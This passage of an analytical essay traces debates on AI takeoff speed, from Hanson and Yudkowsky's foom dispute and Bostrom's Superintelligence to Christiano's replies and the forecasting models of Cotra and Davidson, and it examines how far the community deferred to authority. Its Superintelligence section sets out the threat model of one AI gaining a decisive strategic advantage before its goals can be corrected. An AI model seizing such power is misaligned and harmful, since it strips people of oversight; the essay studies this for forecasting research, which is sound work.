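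Hanson and Yudkowsky also had trouble agreeing on what the claim was. When Hanson described it as growth of over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, Yudkowsky said that this sounded right only for the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that some years of work would come first. He later added that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument. The argument required one AI to get far ahead before anyone could respond, and a takeoff within hours was only one way for that to happen.

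Hanson conceded that Yudkowsky's scenario was possible and said that somebody should work on it. He also said he would expect a jump with computer copies of human brains, because a copy is useless until it is nearly perfect and then suddenly works as well as the original. The first team to succeed could therefore gain a large lead if computing was cheap by then. He denied that AI in general had such a threshold.

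### From blog posts to *Superintelligence*

Yudkowsky tried to make the argument more rigorous in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He now framed it as a question about returns, asking how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by investing thought in improving itself, and how soon it can reinvest that ability.

He explained the difference between the amount and the delay with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the same way, an AI can use an improvement to its own code at once, but it has to wait for a factory to build a better chip. An intelligence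 explosion is fast if the quick improvements alone can sustain it.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If the returns to self-improvement are too low, it fizzles out. If they are just high enough, AI gradually speeds up the economy, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. If they are high and come quickly, one AI takes off. He favoured the third, mainly because evolution did not seem to need increasingly long periods for each further gain in our ancestors' intelligence. He called a brief version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified" and defended it at greater length elsewhere in his report. Even if he read the fossil record correctly, it only covers intelligence up to the human level, which is about where takeoff begins.

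In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky also relied less on the scenario of a small project in a basement. He wrote that the project might belong to a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government, and that one possible trigger was unprecedented spending on computing power. Once sustained self-improvement began, reaching superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years. He noted that the underlying questions had received little attention, and he asked others to turn their positions into models that evidence could contradict.

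Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence*, the following year. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarised its chapter on takeoff for a weekly reading group on LessWrong. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He therefore had much less time in mind for a "moderate" takeoff than many people would guess, and some of what later writers called slow would have been moderate for him. He modelled the process as

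$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and people, and to rise faster after "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might fall, for example because the AI could read the whole internet or move to far more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he could not rule out a slow one.

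The equation is true by definition, so its predictions depend on how effort and recalcitrance change. After crossover, effort grows with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with b equal to 1 in the earlier formula. If recalcitrance rises as the easy improvements run out, b is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low, but he had no measurement of it.

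The next chapter of *Superintelligence* was about what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one project to dominate the world. The argument depends heavily on takeoff speed. If one AI passes all others within days, nobody has time to build a rival or correct a mistake in its goals, so those goals may decide everyone's future. If it takes many years, competitors can catch up, and people may see weaker systems go wrong first. A slow takeoff could still end badly, but showing how would take further arguments.

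### How far people had checked it

Objections to Bostrom's argument were easy to find. Grace set out his reasoning in ten steps, including several assumptions he had left unstated, and told the reading group that she didn't think it held. She doubted that an AI would reach human level with many easy gains still unused. If reading the internet or having more hardware helped, its builders would surely have given it both before then. A commenter replied that a weaker AI might be unable to read, so its ability to use these resources would arrive suddenly. Grace had accepted that a jump was conceivable, but the reply didn't explain why the ability to read would arrive all at once.

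Grace also tried to gauge how near crossover was by imagining that Google made its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend half a percent of their working time searching, the company saves about 0.05% of its labour, and its next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. A project that does most of its own improving would have to supply nearly everything it uses, which is a much bigger step than helping itself a little.

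Hanson also kept objecting. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, LessWrong's index page for the dispute, lists his "I Still Don't Get Foom" from 2014 and another exchange in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took its rapid progress from a simple design as support for his view, while Hanson doubted that a board game could show how complex general intelligence is. On the EA Forum, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argued against the fast takeoff in Bostrom's book, although its author agreed that superhuman AI would probably arrive eventually.

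Still, few critics had engaged in depth with the argument for a local intelligence explosion. In 2011, three years after the first debate, Yudkowsky complimented Hanson by calling him its strongest critic, with "no obvious second contender".

The Jane Street debate was a small test of how people responded to hearing both sides together. Before it, 45 people in the audience agreed that the first to develop such AI would dominate more of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had, and 40 disagreed. Afterwards, 32 agreed and 33 disagreed. The moderator called the count unscientific, and Hanson thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. But both sides lost votes, and 20 fewer people took a position. That was a reasonable response, since two clever people had defended opposite conclusions with little data.

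Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focused on the gaps in the classic case in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his 2022 essay, he describes the classic arguments as suggestive of a real risk but far from complete. Presentations of them often began by arguing for a fast takeoff, then argued that it could let one AI seize power, and built the rest of the case on that. In the interview, he stressed that if the first step fails and AI improves gradually, developers are likely to meet milder versions of the problem while they can still correct them.

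He said that almost none of these objections were wholly original to him. The community already had access to most of them, so it is puzzling that they had not had more influence.

### The replies of 2018

In February 2018 Christiano argued against fast takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*, and persuaded many people. His main point was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone would therefore build an AI that could do nearly everything before anyone built one that could do everything. The weaker AI would already have transformed the economy and military power by the time the stronger one arrived, and the stronger one's makers would have a much smaller lead than in a fast takeoff.

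Christiano's argument works only if an AI that is nearly general is also nearly as useful as a general one. Yudkowsky had offered a counterexample in 2011, pointing out that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not connect you to him. General intelligence could be similar, with few useful steps before the last one. Christiano's argument is strong if general intelligence instead develops like most technologies, where worse versions sell before better ones.

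Christiano also answered the chimpanzee argument, and *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises his reply on the EA Forum. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for being good at technology. When conditions began to favour abilities that happened to help with it, large gains were available quickly because there had been no selection for them before. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should leave fewer such gains untapped. This removes much of the reason to expect a threshold based on our own history, though it doesn't rule one out.

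In 2018, AI Impacts, a forecasting project that Grace ran, also reviewed the main arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress. It found none of them convincing enough to make a jump much more likely in AI than in other technologies, where large jumps are rare. Grace and Christiano had founded the project together, so treating the two replies as entirely independent would count some of the same thinking twice.

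Opinion seems to have moved away from sudden takeoff. Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that lots of people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him and that he didn't feel he understood their view. By 2022, Garfinkel reported that many people in the field no longer found the arguments for sudden takeoff compelling, and that most researchers gave the classic scenario less weight than when they had entered the field. Neither had polled anyone, and Garfinkel was a critic of those arguments, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

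*Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* was posted as a question on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, about fourteen months after the two pieces appeared. The questioner had seen no substantial reply from an established researcher, and wrote that the longer this lasted, the less weight they gave to the possibility that the believers in fast takeoff were right. They had partly been deferring to those believers, and now deferred less because nobody was defending the view.

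### Deference or honest updating

Hanson's objections to fast takeoff had been on the community's own websites for ten years when Christiano published his post. Alexander writes that the post revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. The old arguments persuaded more people when Christiano made them, which suggests that people's views depended partly on who was speaking. Christiano was a respected safety researcher who shared the community's worries about AI, whereas Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario unlikely and expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains.

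Yudkowsky called his chimpanzee evidence light and his computing estimate a guess, and he said in 2013 that hardly anyone had studied the central question. Readers who nevertheless became confident of a fast takeoff must have got some of their confidence elsewhere, and trust in Yudkowsky and Bostrom is an obvious possible source. The commenter quoted earlier described this kind of trust in Yudkowsky.

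But an independent thinker might also have had good reasons to start doubting fast takeoff around 2018. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument addressed the best evidence for a threshold more directly than Hanson had. Christiano also separated the case for gradual progress from Hanson's forecasts about copied brains, which many people found strange. AI had changed too. Between 2008 and 2018, neural networks improved through more data and computing power, and companies sold imperfect AI products long before they had anything like a general one.

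The history also fits poorly with a strict information cascade, because a little contrary public evidence can break one. Hanson dissented publicly from the start, yet belief in fast takeoff persisted for a decade. More likely, Yudkowsky's arguments partly persuaded people, who then became more confident because others who had read the same essays agreed. That would explain why the belief lasted and why a better counterargument could weaken it.

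Some of them may have gone on to defer to Christiano instead. An easy way to tell would be to ask them what Christiano believed. Alexander, who had followed the dispute since 2008, was surprised to learn from talking to Christiano, the leading advocate of slow takeoff, that he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

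## The 2020 biological anchors report

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on LessWrong that estimated a 50% chance of AI transforming the world by about 2050. Earlier arguments for fast takeoff had appeared in essays and debates, but Cotra's report was 169 pages long and came with a spreadsheet in which readers could change her assumptions. It became the best-known forecast of AI timelines of the early 2020s. Although the report was not about takeoff, it also changed how people pictured it.

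### A draft that became the standard reference

According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. The answer could affect millions of dollars in grants. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) traces the project to conversations with two of the funder's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic), but warns readers not to treat the report as either man's view. Christiano was also Cotra's fiancé and, by Alexander's account, her main helper, so their views were not independent.

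Cotra tried to stop people from relying on the draft too heavily. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her numbers as "very much in flux" and said she had not yet dealt with all the feedback. She warned that the draft might contain errors and that its conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also asked people not to share key charts on Facebook or Twitter.

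Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to that announcement. One commenter there called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and thought everyone should derive their timelines from variations on Cotra's model. The commenter adopted her framework but rejected her date, believing she had substantially overestimated the computation needed. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, told lay readers that the report's forecast was the one he found most informative. He later described the report as the biggest influence on his timelines apart from trust in other people.

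Epoch AI (2022), a research group that studies trends in AI, published an illustrated summary of the biological anchors report because it thought few people had read the whole draft, which runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. Epoch also thought the report had probably had a major influence on many safety researchers. If both guesses are right, much of that influence was deference by people who relied on summaries and a single date.

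In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, and someone posted the change on the EA Forum as news. Readers who remembered only the earlier date could do little except replace it with the new one.

### Six guesses from biology

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model", an AI whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford that much. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

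Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to biology for comparisons, which she called anchors. The simplest is the computation a human brain does while a person grows up. The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the first 32 years of life last about 10⁹ seconds, which makes 10²⁴ operations in total. Cotra's central estimate for this anchor was much higher, about 10²⁸, because engineers often fall short of nature's efficiency and because some company would probably have built a transformative model already if 10²⁴ were enough.

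The largest anchor is the computation performed over the whole of evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. If 10²⁰ of them were alive at any time, each performing 10⁵ operations a second, evolution used 10⁴¹ operations to produce the human brain. The figure of 10⁵ is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals are too rare to change the total much.

Three of the six anchors imagine training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra's formula for these is

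$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of operations the model performs in a second of thinking at human speed. She set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a second for writing a grammatical sentence, and could be years for running a company.

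Cotra's figures, as Alexander rounds them, imply 10¹⁴ training examples, so training takes 10³⁰ × H operations, where H is the horizon in seconds. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, it takes 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

The last anchor also assumes a brain's worth of computation, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Yudkowsky had argued from the same genome size in 2008. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because she doubted that researchers could quickly find a design that worked like a genome.

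The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the central estimates and the weights from Cotra's report.

| Anchor | What it compares training to | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human upbringing | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network learning from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | a search for a compact, genome-sized design | 10³³ | 10% |
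| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network learning from weeks to years at a time | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

Each anchor has its own probability distribution, which gives the chance that somebody can afford the training by a given year. Cotra took the weighted average of these chances, not of the numbers in the third column. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

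### The calculation in round numbers

If training needed 10³³ operations with the algorithms of 2020, it would have cost about $10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion dollars) that year, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations.

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. If both halve every 2.5 years, each halves twice by 2025, which cuts the training cost by a factor of sixteen, to $625 trillion. She thought the most expensive training run might cost $1 billion by then, and that spending would double every two years afterwards, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

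In 2025 the cost is therefore 625,000 times the budget, a gap of about 19.3 doublings. Cheaper chips narrow the gap by 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms by another 0.4 and higher spending by 0.5, a total of 1.3. At that rate the gap closes in just under fifteen years, around 2040. Cotra's median was later, largely because she put most of her weight on anchors that need more than 10³³ operations.

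If training needs a thousand times as much computation, the forecast date is only about eight years later, provided spending can keep growing. Anchors based on very different biological assumptions can therefore give similar dates. Alexander noted that four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, and wondered whether their agreement was a sign that they were close to the truth. But the anchors all rely on much the same projections of prices, algorithms and spending, and an error in those would move every date in the same direction.

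He also noticed that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median of 2052, the same as Cotra's, and pointed out that they might have read her report. Treating the two dates as independent evidence therefore risked double counting. 352 AI experts surveyed before the report, who could not have been influenced by it, gave 2062 as the date for AI that could beat humans at every task.

### Where judgement entered

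Cotra was open about how much of this was guesswork, but people who saw only the final curve could not tell. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible, which is a difference of a factor of about a hundred million.

The weights were also judgements. Cotra first put an 80% chance on the long-horizon anchor's computation, or less, being enough, though she could see how someone might say one in three. She then gave the four anchors that required less computation 65% between them, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor. The evolution anchor's 10% was also a remainder. She thought researchers could improve on evolution fairly easily, but she left her estimate of evolution's computation unadjusted, in part as an "easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed.

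Reviewers had raised doubts about this before she published. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022), on the EA Forum, quotes David Roodman's April 2020 review of the draft. He mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, which included many rival anchors at once.

The speed of algorithmic progress was the input that later caused the most trouble. In a passage that Alexander (2026) reprints in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra said she had done "very little research" on it and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the landmark classifier of 2012. The most efficient one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which means the computation required halved about every sixteen months.

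Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but had no such target for a system nobody had built. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two or three years. At 2.5 years, seven years of progress would cut the computation needed about sevenfold, compared with 44-fold in the paper.

Her other source was a 2013 study by Katja Grace of progress in six areas of computing. Cotra hadn't examined it in detail and used Christiano's summary, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months. People who took Cotra's 2050 date on trust were therefore also trusting Christiano's reading of Grace. Cotra told readers this, and said that some would want to raise the estimate and others to lower it.

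An early test of the spreadsheet made its answer look more robust than it was. In 2022 Alexander entered the image classifiers' faster rate, but he also made chips improve more slowly, cut spending and economic growth, and changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes didn't do much, but some of them had opposite effects on the date. In the round-number version above, switching to the sixteen-month rate alone moves the date from 2040 to 2036.

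### From a date to a picture of takeoff

The report was about timelines, but its readers learned to measure progress in effective compute. This is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and it grows by a fairly steady factor each year. People who picture AI moving along such a curve tend to expect weaker systems before stronger ones, and some warning before each.

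Cotra thought that the weaker systems, networks trained on short tasks with methods close to those of 2020, could probably take over or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service and routine programming. This fits Christiano's 2018 argument much better than Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team in a basement. Cotra's model represents deep insights mainly as a gradual fall in the cost of training, though she also considered the chance of breakthroughs.

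Cotra's calculation doesn't imply a smooth takeoff, and even if it is correct in every detail, takeoff could last only weeks. Several tenfold increases in computation might each make little practical difference, and the next might let AI do most AI research. The original model also had no term for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's 2023 report added one.

People connected timelines and takeoff speed anyway. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) invented a character called Humbali, who tells him that if he is wrong about timelines, the world will look more like Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Humbali's example is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. When Yudkowsky's character asks for the missing steps, Humbali answers with an argument only about when AGI will arrive.

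### Yudkowsky's objection

The essay is a series of imaginary conversations with people who had tried to forecast AI from biology. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. He was nearly right about the supercomputers, which reached it in 2008.

In Yudkowsky's view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with more elaborate numbers. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict when AGI will arrive from when computers could first draw 20 watts. He saw no reason to think that brains and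 AIs would be more similar in how they use computation than in how they use electricity.

He also mocked the report's median of 2050 by citing Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. He suspected that this date depended on an adjustable assumption about how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed. He argued that the same halving time, applied to the past, implied that people could have built a professional-level Go program with 2006 methods and only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which reached that level a decade later. In 2006, researchers could barely train deep networks. This was his best technical criticism, because it addressed the input Cotra had studied least.

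He objected that admitting uncertainty could make readers trust a report more. Piling up alternative calculations, he wrote, was "probably going to cause them to give more authority to the whole thing". He thought Cotra should have thrown the model away if the uncertainty was as large as she said.

Yudkowsky uses a fictional character, Humbali, to show how Open Philanthropy's authority affects discussion. Humbali insists that anyone less than certain of their own forecast must move towards Open Philanthropy's, and treats refusal as arrogance. When Yudkowsky asks whose opinions count, Humbali names himself and the people he spends time with. Yudkowsky wrote that he had met an effective altruist who was puzzled, even offended, that Yudkowsky had not moved towards the report's dates, but he said that Open Philanthropy itself didn't argue this way.

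Yudkowsky was right that doubt about one's own forecast is not by itself a reason to favour 2050 over any other date. But an outsider with no forecast has more reason than he had to move towards a careful researcher's estimate, since he had examined the reasoning and rejected it. Yudkowsky also asked readers for a good deal of trust. They could inspect Cotra's spreadsheet, but he relied on a sense, learned over decades, of which possibilities to take seriously, and admitted that he didn't know how to pass it on.

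### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered on LessWrong in December 2021. He had already made his main point in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and by then somebody would probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Read this way, the report gives a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take, and a new approach would only bring the date forward.

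Karnofsky thought Platt's law was a loose fit. His own median for transformative AI was around 2060, forty years away, and he knew people who had used the same report to reach fifteen years or less. He also defended Moravec's prediction of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Given his own estimate, he thought it looked rather good next to the view of most people in 1988, who would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight.

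The soft limit was a good answer to the charge that Cotra had assumed no methods better than 2020's would come along, but she and Karnofsky didn't use the report that way. If 2050 was a late limit, their own medians should have been earlier. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her overall view in 2020 was close to the model's output, and Karnofsky's median was ten years later. He explained that they both tended to push their estimates back because surprising claims carry a burden of proof. That may have been sensible, but it was another judgement, and it cancelled the soft limit he was defending.

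Responding to the complaint about authority, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy had posted a draft for comment, still in several Google documents, and had never promoted it as a grand report. The caveats support his account. But Yudkowsky was objecting to how readers respond to a long and careful document, and Open Philanthropy's modesty could not prevent that response. Karnofsky did concede the main point about Humbali, writing that nothing in the report should change the mind of someone who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

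### Two verdicts in 2026

By February 2026, Alexander had come to think that a median in the 2050s was about twenty years too late, but he thought most of Cotra's reasoning had held up. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, as she expected, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. She had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year when the real figure was about 200%.

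He blamed the image classifiers. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. In the round-number version above, the date moves from 2040 to 2030 if algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Correcting the anchors would produce the same shift only if Cotra had overestimated the computation needed about 5,000-fold.

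Some readers had noticed the weakness years earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast depended on very few numbers and questioned how reliable the number for algorithms was. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also criticised her for entering such rates as single values, which made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

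A rebuttal soon appeared on LessWrong, whose writer thought Alexander had been too easy on the method. Rough estimates work when each guess is only slightly wrong. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But one guess about something the forecaster doesn't understand can ruin the estimate. The writer saw the evolution anchor as a warning because most of the computation it counted happened inside worms, which have no obvious bearing on how anyone will build AI. Alexander had found that removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changed the result. This didn't reassure the writer, who thought a process that produced such strange estimates gave little reason to trust the sensible-looking ones.

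They also disagreed about whether AI development had changed in the way Yudkowsky expected. From about 2024, developers got large gains by letting models work longer on each question. Alexander thought this change was too small to count as a new paradigm, while the rebuttal treated it as the sort of change that a model of training costs would miss. A commenter partly agreed with Alexander, arguing that the extra thinking soon becomes too expensive to replace larger training runs for long.

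Alexander's main evidence is that Cotra's framework gives a believable date with corrected inputs. The analyst John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's version of the model and got 2030. This result supports the model's structure, but less than it seems to. Crox had data from 2020 to 2025 that Cotra could not have had. AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he compared the new date with current opinion, and many of the people who hold that opinion learned to think about AI from Cotra's report.

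Yudkowsky's rebuttal also proves less than he wanted. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and events have favoured him. But he also thought that scaling up the GPT design would probably stall at about the level of GPT-4, and he declined to name a median year. Someone who deferred to him instead of Cotra in 2021 would have had a better sense of urgency but would have been more wrong about where progress would come from.

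One commenter on the rebuttal had faced a smaller version of Cotra's problem in 2015, when an employer asked for the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions produced estimates that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The commenter left out the number, explained why in the introduction, and gave readers a chart of possible outcomes and how to respond to them.

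## The 2023 takeoff report and the models built on it

Cotra's 2020 model had no term for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson added one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) and used it to estimate how long takeoff would last. His median was about three years. Later forecasters reused his model, including some who rejected nearly every number in it.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

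Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that people do with their brains or could do remotely, so a plumber's diagnosis counts but turning the wrench doesn't. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, firms could make the necessary changes within a year, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

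AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

The period Davidson measured ends roughly where takeoff in the usual sense begins, at human-level AI. He estimated separately that getting from there to superintelligence, AI far beyond people at nearly everything, would probably take less than a year. Someone who hears only that he expects a three-year takeoff could easily think he means the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

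### How the feedback loop works

In the model, what AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of algorithmic efficiency, operations per dollar, and dollars spent. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³² operations to train AI able to do 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ to train AI able to do all of them.

He based this 10,000-fold gap on several weak pieces of evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or roughly a 100,000-fold increase. He also extrapolated "heroically" from data on brain size and IQ, which suggested a gap of only a hundredfold. He thought a gap anywhere from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold was plausible.

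Suppose a training run produces AI that can do half the tasks in AI research. The human researchers move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human effort. If AI keeps pace on its own half, research output doubles. It can do better than that, because developers can run huge numbers of copies, but the tasks still left to people limit the gain. On Davidson's best guess about that limit, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by somewhere between

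$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

Automating a fifth of research therefore speeds it up by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating three quarters speeds it up by a factor of 4 to 64. Faster research produces better algorithms and cheaper chips, and a growing economy gives developers more money to spend. The next big training run then uses more effective compute, the resulting AI can do more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

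Davidson assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" to AI's value once it could automate about 6% of the economy's tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run would then triple each year until it reached a cap. If the gap is small, this increase in spending alone could cross most of it quickly.

The loop doesn't have to accelerate. From historical data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of the total research effort ever put into algorithms makes them 2^1.25 times as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the research done per year by 2^a. In the formula used earlier for Yudkowsky's argument, dI/dt = cI^b, let I be the efficiency of the algorithms. Then

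$$b = 1 + a - \frac{1}{1.25} = a + 0.2$$

If a is 1, b is 1.2 and progress keeps accelerating until it meets a limit outside the formula. If researchers have to wait for experiments on scarce chips, a could be below 0.8, and each doubling would take longer than the last. For progress to accelerate, doubling efficiency must produce at least 74% more research. Davidson thought acceleration was more likely than not, but the figure of 1.25 relied partly on an estimate of past spending that he called "shaky". If the true figure is 1, even a = 1 gives only steady exponential growth.

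In 2013, Yudkowsky had asked for models of this kind, which evidence could contradict. Davidson presented his model as a version of Yudkowsky's argument with quantitative predictions.

### The estimates

Davidson's rough calculation assumed a 10,000-fold gap and no help from AI, and gave a takeoff of about eight years. A more careful calculation under the same assumptions gave twelve years, and adding AI's help cut that to five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the median fell to about three years, partly because the typical simulation had a smaller gap.

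| Chance that takeoff is no longer than this | Simulations | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The simulated figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100. Davidson's own range is wider because AI might jump past several stages at once, which would shorten takeoff, and because delays in building and using AI would lengthen it. He put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%.

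Christiano had persuaded many people that progress would be gradual, and some of them took this to mean it would be slow. Davidson agreed that takeoff would probably be continuous but found it could still last less than a year. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but still terrifying. He had previously called such a takeoff slow himself, and wrote his summary of Davidson's report as "penance".

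### What Davidson kept from Cotra

Davidson took his estimates of how much computation AGI would need from Cotra's report and raised them tenfold, because replacing all cognitive work is harder than transforming the world. He also lowered the chance that training would need more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

This borrowed input affected the length of takeoff more than any other in the model. When he replaced it with a distribution with a median of about 10³¹ operations, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

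Using Cotra's requirements, Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043, compared with 2053 in hers. In his best-guess scenario, AI's help with research and economic growth brought the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brought it forward by about two. He also assumed that developers could make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished AI think for longer.

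He also kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress. Most measurements he knew of showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed her "conservative" assumption of a 2.5-year doubling time for AGI. He noted that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Elsewhere in the report, to explain why superintelligence would follow AGI so quickly, he wrote that AI software was already doubling roughly every year.

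By 2023, two long reports contained much the same lightly researched guess, so a reader who treated them as independent forecasts would have counted it twice.

Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists both reports and says that the funder has no institutional view on AI. Readers can learn from this not to treat Davidson's dates as the funder's, but they can't learn how much he took from Cotra.

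### Changing the numbers but keeping the model

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and put it online. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a playground where visitors can enter their own values for the model's inputs. This protects against deference, because anyone who doubts that AGI needs 10³⁶ operations can enter another number and see how the results change.

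Even a user who changes every number in the model still accepts its variables. It has no input for training data or for the practice environments in which AI learns. It also assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, and it treats every later idea as reducing that amount. Yudkowsky expected new methods whose effect nobody could estimate in advance, and no setting can represent that view.

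Whether this is deference depends on why the user accepts the variables. A user who has considered the alternatives and concluded that computing power drives progress has an independent impression, but one who uses the model because everyone else does is deferring to Cotra and Davidson. That user may not notice the deference, because choosing the model's thirty numbers feels much like independent thinking.

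Fifty people who enter their own numbers could all be wrong for the same reason, such as a shortage of data, even though their dates will differ and the average will look like the judgement of a crowd. They are like the people in Barnett's example who all judged the chicken by its strut.

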